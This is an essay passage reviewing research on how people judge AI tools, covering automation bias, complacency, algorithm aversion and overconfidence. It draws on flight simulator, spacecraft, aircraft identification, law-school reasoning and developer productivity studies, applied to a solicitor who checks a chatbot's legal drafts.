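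Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI as they do about other people, although that reasoning may not work for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. Its error rate was about a fifth on both the problems people found easy and those they found hard.

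The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and paid them for accuracy. On average, participants expected it to get 80% right, which was almost exactly correct. But they expected about 90% on the problems people find easiest, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

Participants also learned too much from single results. They predicted how ChatGPT would do on one hard problem, saw how it had done on another problem, and predicted again. A failure lowered their expectations more if the failed problem was easy for people, and a success raised them more if the problem was hard for people. The estimated difference between the easiest and hardest problems was about 5 percentage points after a failure and about 13 after a success. In this experiment, then, impressive successes misled people more than silly mistakes did, so the solicitor may be at more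 risk from an excellent lease summary than from an obvious blunder.

Feedback helps some people with this, but not everyone. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and see whether their choice succeeded. The AI got 66% of both the easy and the hard problems right, while people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. Half the participants saw the AI presented in human terms, with the name Morgan, and the other half saw it described as a "black box". After 60 rounds, 55% of the Morgan group chose the best policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. In the black-box group, 73% chose the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything.

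The reduction in all-AI choices is the firmer result because it also appeared in an earlier run with 309 people. In that run, the black-box description did not lead more people to the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants hadn't realised which problems were hard, so they labelled the problems by school level in the later run.

Over 20 problems, half of them easy, someone who gave everything to the AI would lose about one correct answer compared with the best policy, while someone who refused to use it would lose about four. The person who refused would also see nothing that might change their mind, as in the hot stove effect. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a user who fully projects human difficulty onto AI always ends up at one of these extremes. Once such a user decides that the AI is better than people at one kind of task, they conclude that it must be better at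 the other kind too. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), likewise found that people expected an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Strange mistakes put people off more than ordinary ones. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions with pre-written answers checked by people. The first three answers were helpful and the last two were useless. For half the parents, the useless answers were understandable mix-ups, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was about the best brand. The other half saw odder mistakes, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Trust fell 75% more after the odd mistakes, and 39% of the parents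 who saw them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of those who saw the odd mistakes (about 6 people) used the chatbot within three weeks, compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15).

An odd answer from a person would suggest that they hadn't understood the question at all. But Dewey matches questions to answers using a different measure of similarity from a human reader's, so it can give some answers that are far off and still be right most of the time.

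The evidence on easy mistakes is mixed. Anthis and colleagues expected people to pay less to use their diagram-making AI if its errors had been on simple diagrams rather than complex ones. For a chance to win 50 cents, people bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable. People's general expectations of AI did fall more after the errors on simple diagrams. An exploratory analysis found a clear effect on bids only among people who rarely or never read or watch material about AI, and only when they had seen five errors in ten tasks. Knowing something about AI may therefore make people less likely to judge it like a person, but reading about AI is different from using it, and the finding needs a separate test.

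Dreyfuss and Raux leave open whether people who know little about a tool are wrong to judge it by how difficult tasks are for humans. Judging a model afresh on every type of task would avoid the errors this causes, but it could take so long that people would miss out on a useful tool. The harm from a wrong guess also depends on the work. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities.

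### Judging AI by one system, or by an old one

People also generalise from one AI system to others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, gave 205 people a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. Each group then rated how likely the same kind of decision-maker, doing the same job in Kentucky, was to get such calculations wrong. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

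The gap was about the same among 202 people with a background in computing or technology. In a further study with 502 people, it was no smaller among those who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. The gap seemed to arise because participants thought algorithms were more alike than people are. Longoni and colleagues consider that belief unfounded for government systems, which different agencies and contractors build separately. It would be more reasonable for two legal chatbots that run on the same underlying model, since they may well share its faults.

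The same assumption also misleads people who have tried only an old system. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises an April 2026 argument by Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, that two groups of people were talking past each other. The first group had tried the free version of ChatGPT, or its voice mode, and judged AI by the silly mistakes it made. The second group used the newest models of the time, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as agents for professional work in programming, mathematics and research. They had watched these agents restructure entire codebases and find security flaws on their own.

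Karpathy was mainly correcting the first group, but his explanation also limits what the second group can conclude. He said progress has been rapid on tasks whose results a computer can check, because developers can automatically reward a model for getting them right. Progress is harder to produce and measure in writing or advice. A programmer who has seen an agent finish a week's work in an hour has good evidence about what AI can do in programming, but much weaker evidence about how well it can write a solicitor's letters to clients.

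This was one well-placed person's observation, and Karpathy did not survey anyone or measure the size of either group. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) added a detail that makes the first group's mistake easy to understand. He pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, which gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, although people would naturally expect the AI they can speak with to be the cleverest one.

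Axios' *The three realities of AI* added a third group, "resisters", who understand AI, believe they know where it is heading and want no part of it. If there are many resisters, a low opinion of AI is not by itself a sign of outdated experience. Axios also cited an Anthropic report that found experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Practice may have made them better, or people who were already getting good results may have been more likely to keep using AI.

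There is little survey evidence on how access affects people's judgement. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, but this figure combines users of free and paid versions. Michigan Public (2026) reported in June that most American users have free versions, and that free ChatGPT users could send ten messages every five hours before being moved to a weaker model. Someone could therefore form a single opinion of "ChatGPT" from a conversation with two different models. None of these figures connects the version people use with how risky they think AI is.

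An outdated impression can make AI seem riskier or safer than it is. A lawyer who saw an old free model invent court cases may overestimate how often a current model does so, and may also underestimate what a criminal could do with an AI agent that finds security flaws.

### What one vivid case can prove

A single anecdote can be enough to refute a general claim about AI. If a supplier says that its legal research tool never invents cases, one confirmed invention proves the supplier wrong, however many correct answers follow. One success can likewise refute the claim that AI cannot do a certain job. But the example has to involve the system that the claim is about. A blunder by ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026 disproved the idea that chatbots no longer made such blunders, but it had no bearing on claims about the best model available to paying users.

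One case doesn't show how often an AI tool fails, and a widely shared case is especially weak evidence. A tool that handles a million requests will produce about 10,000 failures if it fails once in 100 requests, and about 100 if it fails once in 10,000. A newspaper could run the same story about a single failure at either rate, so a reader can't tell from the story which rate is true.

A failure on a request that the user chose without knowing the outcome is better evidence. If the solicitor's first request fails, that result is 100 times as likely from a tool that fails once in 100 uses as from one that fails once in 10,000. She would be right to become more suspicious. But if she had good reason beforehand to think the lower rate was 100 times more probable, she should now consider the two rates equally likely. Her estimate is still very imprecise because, as already described, the sample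 is so small.

A single case can also reveal a cause that may apply to many others. If a chatbot's knowledge ends in April 2024 and it doesn't look anything up, one wrong answer about a later change in the law is reason to doubt its answers about any change after that date. The solicitor can test this explanation by asking about other recent changes and rewording her questions. If the tool answers most of these correctly, the first failure probably had some other cause.

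A rough rate is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose that checking the citations in one of the chatbot's drafts costs £20 of the solicitor's time, and filing an invented case would cost the firm £50,000. Checking is worthwhile if the chatbot invents a case in more than one draft in 2,500. If the true rate were that low, the chance of finding two or more invented cases in 200 uses would be about 0.3%. The two cases she found are therefore enough to justify checking every citation, although they are too few to show whether the rate is nearer 0.5% or 3%.

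## Whether repeated use strengthens or weakens automation bias

The solicitor now has good reason to check every citation in the chatbot's drafts. But she may no longer be checking them after another 200 uses, because using a tool changes people's habits as well as their beliefs. Psychologists were studying this problem in simulated cockpits and control rooms decades before chatbots existed. They call it complacency, which means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. A complacent user may go months without making a mistake, because most of what she fails to check is fine. When the system fails, complacency can lead to automation bias.

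### How steady automation dulls attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability was constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied.

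Complacency therefore needs very little experience to develop. It also seems to depend on how busy people are. Participants who only had to monitor the system caught its failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation was constant or variable. A solicitor who skims a draft between phone calls is more like the participants who had to fly the plane while monitoring the system.

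Automation bias also occurs when people aren't busy. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research and found it in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that took a lot of work to verify. They warn that the literature is fragmented and that few studies tested statistically whether people made more errors with the aid than without it. Still, the finding fits legal work, where checking that a case exists takes a minute but checking whether a 60-page judgment supports the point in the draft may take an hour. Even on a quiet day, a solicitor is more likely to accept the chatbot's account of the judgment without checking it than to accept that the case exists without looking it up.

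Practice alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". Professional skill, as distinct from experience with the aid, may help somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less than others, though still often. The 2010 review also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They may not prevent it altogether, but one kind of training has reduced it.

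### Hearing about failures and meeting them

In experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology, engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis. Before accepting it, students could check it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

In an early experiment in the series, the aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system any more closely when the aid reported no problems.

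In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried the reverse, using missed alarms as the failures in training. They told all 24 students, one of whom they later excluded, that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

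Three faults later, the aid missed another one, and the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned as much from a single missed alarm on the job as the others had learned from the training.

The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the final fault, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. Students who had learned not to rely on the alarm were no warier of the diagnosis, although the same aid produced both. The groups had only about a dozen people each, so the percentages are rough, but together with the early experiment, they suggest that people learn about the particular failure they have met.

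If lawyers learn like this, the solicitor has learned from the chatbot's two invented cases to check that cases exist. She may still not check whether a real case says what the chatbot claims, or look for a ruling against her client that the chatbot left out.

### Smooth use compared with one failure

The solicitor has also seen about 198 outputs with no obvious fault, and these might undo what the two failures taught her. In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, compared the effects of smooth use and failure in 88 students, using the same kind of spacecraft simulation. The students had hours of training, passed a test and heard that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. Half then met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After that, the aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one at the end. The researchers counted how many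 students in each group of 22 followed it:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **No earlier failure** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| **One earlier failure** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Only 2 of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. How long the aid had worked smoothly made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. But with only 11 errors, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

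Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses without an earlier failure, trust in the aid rose over the first hour and a half, but checking did not decline significantly. They kept opening about 92% of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis. This is evidence against the loop between trust and checking described earlier, at least over two hours in a laboratory where the students knew that researchers were watching them. Students who had met an early failure opened about 97% of the information throughout and did not take measurably longer.

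Their trust fell sharply after that first failure. It recovered slowly as the aid got later diagnoses right, but never reached the other group's level. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, likewise concluded that failures affect people more strongly than trouble-free use does.

Looking at the right information did not always stop students from following a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened everything they needed to reject it. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. In the missed-alarm experiment, too, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the relevant information first. A law firm that records whether its lawyers opened the law report would count similar cases as careful checks.

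It is also unclear how well the Berlin results carry over to professional work. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors, concludes that the remedies tested so far, including those aimed at verification, have had little success.

### A curve in nine countries

The Berlin students gained experience of one aid. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) instead studied how people's general background in AI affects their use of advice from a system they have never used. They expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people with no background in AI would distrust it, those with a little would rely on it too much, and those with a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

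The researchers tested this on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the US, China, Russia and the UK. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on features such as the shape of its tail. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and whether it was right. In one condition, participants received no recommendation.

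They measured background in AI with an index that combines three scores. The score they call familiarity, which makes up two-fifths of the index, covers hearing or reading about AI rather than using it. Another two-fifths is experience, which covers programming and whether people had used certain applications and recognised them as AI. The last fifth is knowledge, which comes from two quiz questions. The researchers then estimated how often people at each level would change their answer after advice from the AI:

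| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All the scores show the predicted rise and fall, but this pattern is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right, so a changed answer could be either a mistake or a correction. People at the top of the index changed their answers 16% of the time, compared with 20% for people at the bottom. If the rate at the bottom shows aversion, the even lower rate at the top can't by itself show good judgement.

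Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that people become better at telling good advice from bad with more background in AI, as the correction hypothesis predicts. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes to their answers that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

It is also hard to say where any particular person is on the curve. In the raw averages, people changed their answers most when their index score was about 0.2, near the middle of the sample, which would put about half the participants past the peak. The statistical model's coefficients put the peak at about 0.42. Three-quarters of participants scored below roughly 0.31, so by this estimate most had not reached the peak. The far end of the knowledge curve is especially uncertain because only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

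It is unclear where the solicitor would fall on this curve, because she would score well for recognising that a chatbot is AI but perhaps poorly for programming and on the quiz. The survey also took place in 2022, when few people had used anything like her chatbot. At most, the curve shows that a little background in AI, most of it not hands-on use, can be associated with following AI advice more readily.

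### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets had more background in AI, scoring 0.41 on a reweighted version of the index, compared with 0.25 for the civilians.

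The headline result comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to get the answer right. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of 516 trials, compared with 9.0% of 1,592 trials for civilians. Both percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the trial totals appear to include trials in which the AI was right. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which should have produced about 524 trials with advice for cadets and 1,560 for civilians, close to the reported totals. Only about half of these trials could have produced automation bias. Looking only at trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians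 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%).

The same arithmetic raises doubts about the results for algorithm aversion, which were 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. If the AI was right in about half the trials, both groups rejected correct advice about 90% of the time. Young people who mostly find AI exciting are unlikely to distrust it that much. The count more probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who kept it. The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals are hard to reconcile with that description. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

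Automation aversion can also be deadly. They give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians, whatever the source of the advice. Without a better measure of aversion, it is difficult to tell how much of the cadets' advantage came from spotting bad advice and how much from generally sticking to their first answer.

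One result does suggest that cadets were discerning about which advice to follow. They changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. These descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to them couldn't improve anyone's score in the experiment, though it would usually help in real life.

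The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in the practice rounds. The civilians identified 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer when a tested system disagrees. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

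The most relevant result for the solicitor is that people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, once the statistical model accounted for which group they belonged to. The headline comparison does not show this. If experience with AI had protected the cadets, one would expect the more experienced people within each group to make fewer such errors. However, the model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey.

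Some aspect of the cadets' background may still have protected them from automation bias, but they differed from the civilians in too many ways to identify which one. West Point selects its students, teaches them about AI and prepares them for decisions that could kill people. The cadets also came from one country rather than nine and took the survey three years later. The researchers argue that the delay matters little because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. But chatbots became commonplace in those three years, so civilians surveyed in 2025 might have behaved more like the cadets.

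Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the cadets' results to training, but the comparison cannot establish that. The article also describes the cadets as less likely to trust a mistaken chatbot, although the experiment did not use a chatbot. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

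### Experience with language models

The best-controlled of these experiments used simulated alarms and diagnoses. One important difference from chatbots is that participants got feedback on their mistakes, whereas a chatbot gives no signal when it invents a case. In the spacecraft simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so a student who accepted a bad diagnosis soon found out. In the missed-alarm experiment, the researchers told students during training which faults they had failed to detect.

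Some direct evidence favours familiarity. Kaur (2023), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Reliance on AI Advice*, reports two studies in which people with experience of ChatGPT were better at accepting its correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. Seeing it make a mistake lowered their trust and made them verify more of its later advice, much as in the Berlin experiments. People still found it easier to tell when another person was wrong than when ChatGPT was. This master's thesis is limited evidence because it studied a version of ChatGPT that is now more than three years out of date, but the confidence hypothesis would not predict its finding about experience.

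The 2026 experiments described earlier only partly fit this. The experiment with the diagram-making AI shows that people notice failures, but it doesn't show that they learn when to expect them. The skin lesion experiment found no sign that calibration improved.

A chatbot may also be harder to distrust than a warning light because it writes fluently. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that confident wording makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. If it does, the Berlin results may overstate how much a user would learn from one wrong answer among hundreds of well-written ones.

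### Which experience helps

The evidence suggests that users become less prone to automation bias by encountering and recognising failures rather than through hours of smooth use. One wrong diagnosis increased the Berlin students' vigilance more than 15 additional correct ones reduced it, and experiencing a missed alarm worked far better than being told that alarms could be missed. Smooth use raised trust without making people any better at catching errors, and in the flight simulator 20 minutes of constant automation made them worse. The solicitor's year of experience is therefore useful mainly because the chatbot invented two cases and she found out. A colleague who has used the same chatbot just as often but never noticed a mistake may be no better prepared than a beginner.

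How long the protection lasts is unknown. The longest of the Berlin sessions took about two hours, and trust was already recovering by the end. The solicitor may have last found an invented case eight months ago, which would have given her trust far longer to recover.

As AI tools improve, fewer users will see them fail, so fewer will have the experience that helps reduce automation bias. Lyell and Coiera write, in a review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that studies have consistently found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

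A more reliable tool can be safer even if its users check it less carefully. Suppose an old chatbot gets 100 drafts in 1,000 wrong, and a wary solicitor catches 80 of them, so 20 go out. A new chatbot gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong, but she has become so used to good drafts that she misses nine of them. The firm still sends out fewer than half as many bad drafts as before. That improvement comes from the chatbot, though. Her review now stops one bad draft in 1,000 instead of 80, so a managing partner can no longer count on it as much of a safeguard.

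## Why feeling skilled with AI can mislead

The managing partner can rely on the solicitor's review only to the extent that it stops bad drafts. Asking the solicitor how many she stops requires her to judge her own work with the chatbot, which is different from judging the chatbot. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts the chatbot writes contain a serious error. The solicitor may know that figure exactly and still believe she catches nine of the ten when she catches only five. She would then expect one bad draft in every 100 to leave the firm, when five do.

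She could also misjudge how much the chatbot adds to her work. *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* cites research suggesting that people who succeed with outside help, such as hints, can attribute the success to their own ability. A user who makes this mistake may feel more skilled whenever the developer improves the tool.

### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge their work with AI. Their paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later appeared in a journal as *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*. In the first of two studies, 246 US adults answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside them on the screen. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. After finishing, they estimated how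 many problems they had got right.

Participants using ChatGPT averaged 13.0 correct answers, but on average they thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly better than the participants who used it.

The second study, with 452 people, had its own comparison group and promised a bonus for accurate estimates:

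| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With ChatGPT** | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| **Without AI** | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised scores by more than a third, but people overestimated themselves by about the same amount with and without it. Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore stronger than this comparison supports. Discrimination was also almost the same, at 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without.

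AI can make overconfidence worse under some conditions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which 27% of answers were right without AI and 9% with it. The AI must have been wrong about most of those questions, so the fall in accuracy doesn't apply to ordinary use. But people's willingness to admit that they didn't know also fell, from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

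Much of the error in the law-school problems came from participants overrating ChatGPT. After the first study, they estimated on average that it would get nearly 18 of the 20 problems right on its own. A few impossible answers above 20 inflate that average, but it was also about 18 among 81 people whose answers show no sign of this problem. Those 81 had expected about 16.4 before they started. Using ChatGPT for 20 problems, with no feedback on their answers, moved their estimates further from the truth, as the confidence hypothesis predicts.

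For many participants, judging their own work had become almost the same as judging the tool. 59% said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, pasting in questions without assessing its answers critically. The solicitor does more when she edits a draft, so she has to judge both the chatbot's contribution and her own.

### What AI literacy had to do with it

Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a 31-item questionnaire. Participants in the first study completed it after working on the problems, and the ChatGPT group completed it in the second study. People rated their own technical understanding of AI, ability to appraise it critically and ability to use it in practice, so the scores measure what they thought they knew.

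People who rated their technical understanding more highly overestimated their results more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. The effect is small. In the second study, someone whose rating was one standard deviation above average would be expected to overestimate by about two-thirds of a problem more than the average person. People with higher ratings expected to get more problems right, but the ratings did not predict how many they got right.

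Practical application, the closest of the three scores to hands-on familiarity, had no statistically reliable link with overestimation in either study. The studies are therefore weak evidence that using AI makes people overconfident. They may not even show that technical knowledge makes people overconfident, since people who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire may also do so when estimating their test performance. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but correlations between self-ratings can't show that one causes the other.

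In the second study, people who claimed more technical understanding were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The correlation was −0.21, compared with a statistically unreliable −0.10 in the first study. This could be another effect of generous self-rating, because someone who is nearly certain of every answer can't rate the right ones much higher than the wrong ones.

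### The Dunning–Kruger effect and the role of luck

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that people who did badly on a test overestimated their performance, while people who did well underestimated theirs. The usual explanation of this Dunning–Kruger effect is that people need the same skills to judge an answer as to produce it. By that explanation, a weak lawyer who wrote a bad argument would fail to see its flaws.

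Luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 trainees of identical ability take a 20-question test, and each has a 50% chance of getting any question right. All of them correctly expect to score 10. By chance, the bottom quarter will average about 7 and the top quarter about 13. On a chart, the worst performers would appear to overestimate themselves by about three points and the best to underestimate themselves by the same amount, although nobody had misjudged their ability.

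This is an example of regression to the mean. Extreme scores usually contain some luck, which people don't include when they estimate their own ability. Luck affects scores more on shorter and noisier tests. The same pattern appears with 100 trainees or 100,000, so a larger sample doesn't help. One remedy is to sort people by their scores on one test and measure their errors on another. Both groups of trainees would average about 10 on the second test, and the pattern would disappear.

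Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider the effect a statistical artefact, and used a computational model to reduce the problem. The model treats each person's score as partly due to chance and partly due to an underlying ability, θ. A person's expected share of right answers is Φ(θ), and their expected estimate of that share is Φ((θ + b)/σ), where Φ converts any number into a probability. A bias, b, above zero raises everyone's estimates, and a noise level, σ, above 1 makes estimates follow ability less closely.

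The researchers count a result as a Dunning–Kruger effect only if b is above zero and σ is above 1. In the second study, the model's central estimates for people without AI were b = 0.75 and σ = 1.53. With these values, someone whose ability is worth 6 right answers out of 20 would guess about 11, while someone whose ability is worth 16 would guess about 17. Both are overconfident, but the weaker person overestimates their score by about 5 answers, compared with about 1 for the stronger person.

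For people with ChatGPT, σ was 1.01 in the first study and 1.13 in the second (95% interval 0.93 to 1.36). Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the effect disappeared with AI, but the raw figures still resemble it. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. In their model, this difference comes from a bias that everyone shared, because people with high scores have less room to overestimate. The interval for the second study also allows for a modest effect.

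ChatGPT had also made people's scores more alike. In the first study, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. Such similar scores make it hard to tell whether better users judge themselves more accurately. The model also doesn't test the usual explanation of the effect, because it assigns the same σ to everyone in a group, whatever their ability.

The average overestimate is better supported. It compares a whole group's estimates with the same group's scores, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. The link with AI literacy has the weaknesses already described, but this objection doesn't undermine it, because the researchers measured literacy separately from the test. The objection doesn't apply to the nine-country curve of automation bias either, because that study sorted people by their background in AI.

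### Judging AI health information

In *The Illusion of Knowing*, Liao, Chuan and colleagues (2026) had 506 people judge the accuracy of AI-generated health information in a two-wave study. They found the classic pattern in which low performers overestimate their abilities and high performers underestimate theirs. The strength of the pattern depended on what people knew about cancer, the health topic used, but the conference abstract does not report effect sizes or whether knowledge made the pattern stronger or weaker. Luck could account for some or all of the pattern unless the researchers used one measure to sort people by performance and a separate one to calculate how far they misjudged their abilities.

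If the pattern is real, it differs from the law-school result, where even the best performers overestimated themselves. The tasks may explain the difference. Liao and colleagues asked people to judge AI-written text, so participants' scores would depend largely on their own ability to spot errors. In the law-school studies, ChatGPT could supply the answer, and people with different abilities often got similar scores.

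Whether people overestimate themselves also depends on how hard the test is relative to their expectations. In the first law-school study, the average estimate of 16.5 was higher than anyone's score, so even the top group was unlikely to underestimate itself. People can also underestimate themselves on average. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a six-point final test. Those without AI beat their predictions by an average of 0.93 points, and those with only an AI assistant beat theirs by 0.53. The differences among the experiment's five groups were not statistically significant.

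Domain knowledge might also explain part of the difference. Someone who knows about cancer treatment can recognise a false claim about it without help from the AI. The logic problems required no specialist knowledge, and people could check an answer only by working through it. The solicitor can recognise false claims in the same way when the chatbot describes the housing law she practises every day. If it describes Swiss tax law, she may feel just as capable of reviewing the draft, but she has little to check it against.

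### Developers who felt faster

Experienced professionals can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

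Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers' predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they could never observe directly because they did each task only once. Using AI may also have felt easier. Some developers said it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

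Becker and colleagues took most of their measurements from the developers' own records of how long each task took, and screen recordings gave similar results. The developers' impression was therefore contradicted by times they had written down themselves. The solicitor could likewise time her own letters and toss a coin to decide which ones to write with the chatbot.

Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down with AI about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to work faster with AI. But a second developer later told the researchers that they had over 100 hours of experience, and including that developer reduced the apparent gain to about zero, though two people are too few to show what long practice does.

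Developers' expertise may even have contributed to the slowdown, since AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. An expert who could write the code from memory has less to gain from a tool but still has to read its output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

The trial is good evidence of a mistaken belief because it measured the effect directly and did not sort people by a noisy score, so regression to the mean can't explain the result. But it involved only 16 developers working on large, mature projects. It also measured speed, and people who misjudge how much time a tool saves may still judge its error rate well.

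People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which freelance developers completed a standard programming task 56% faster but estimated the gain at about 35%.

### What happened with newer tools

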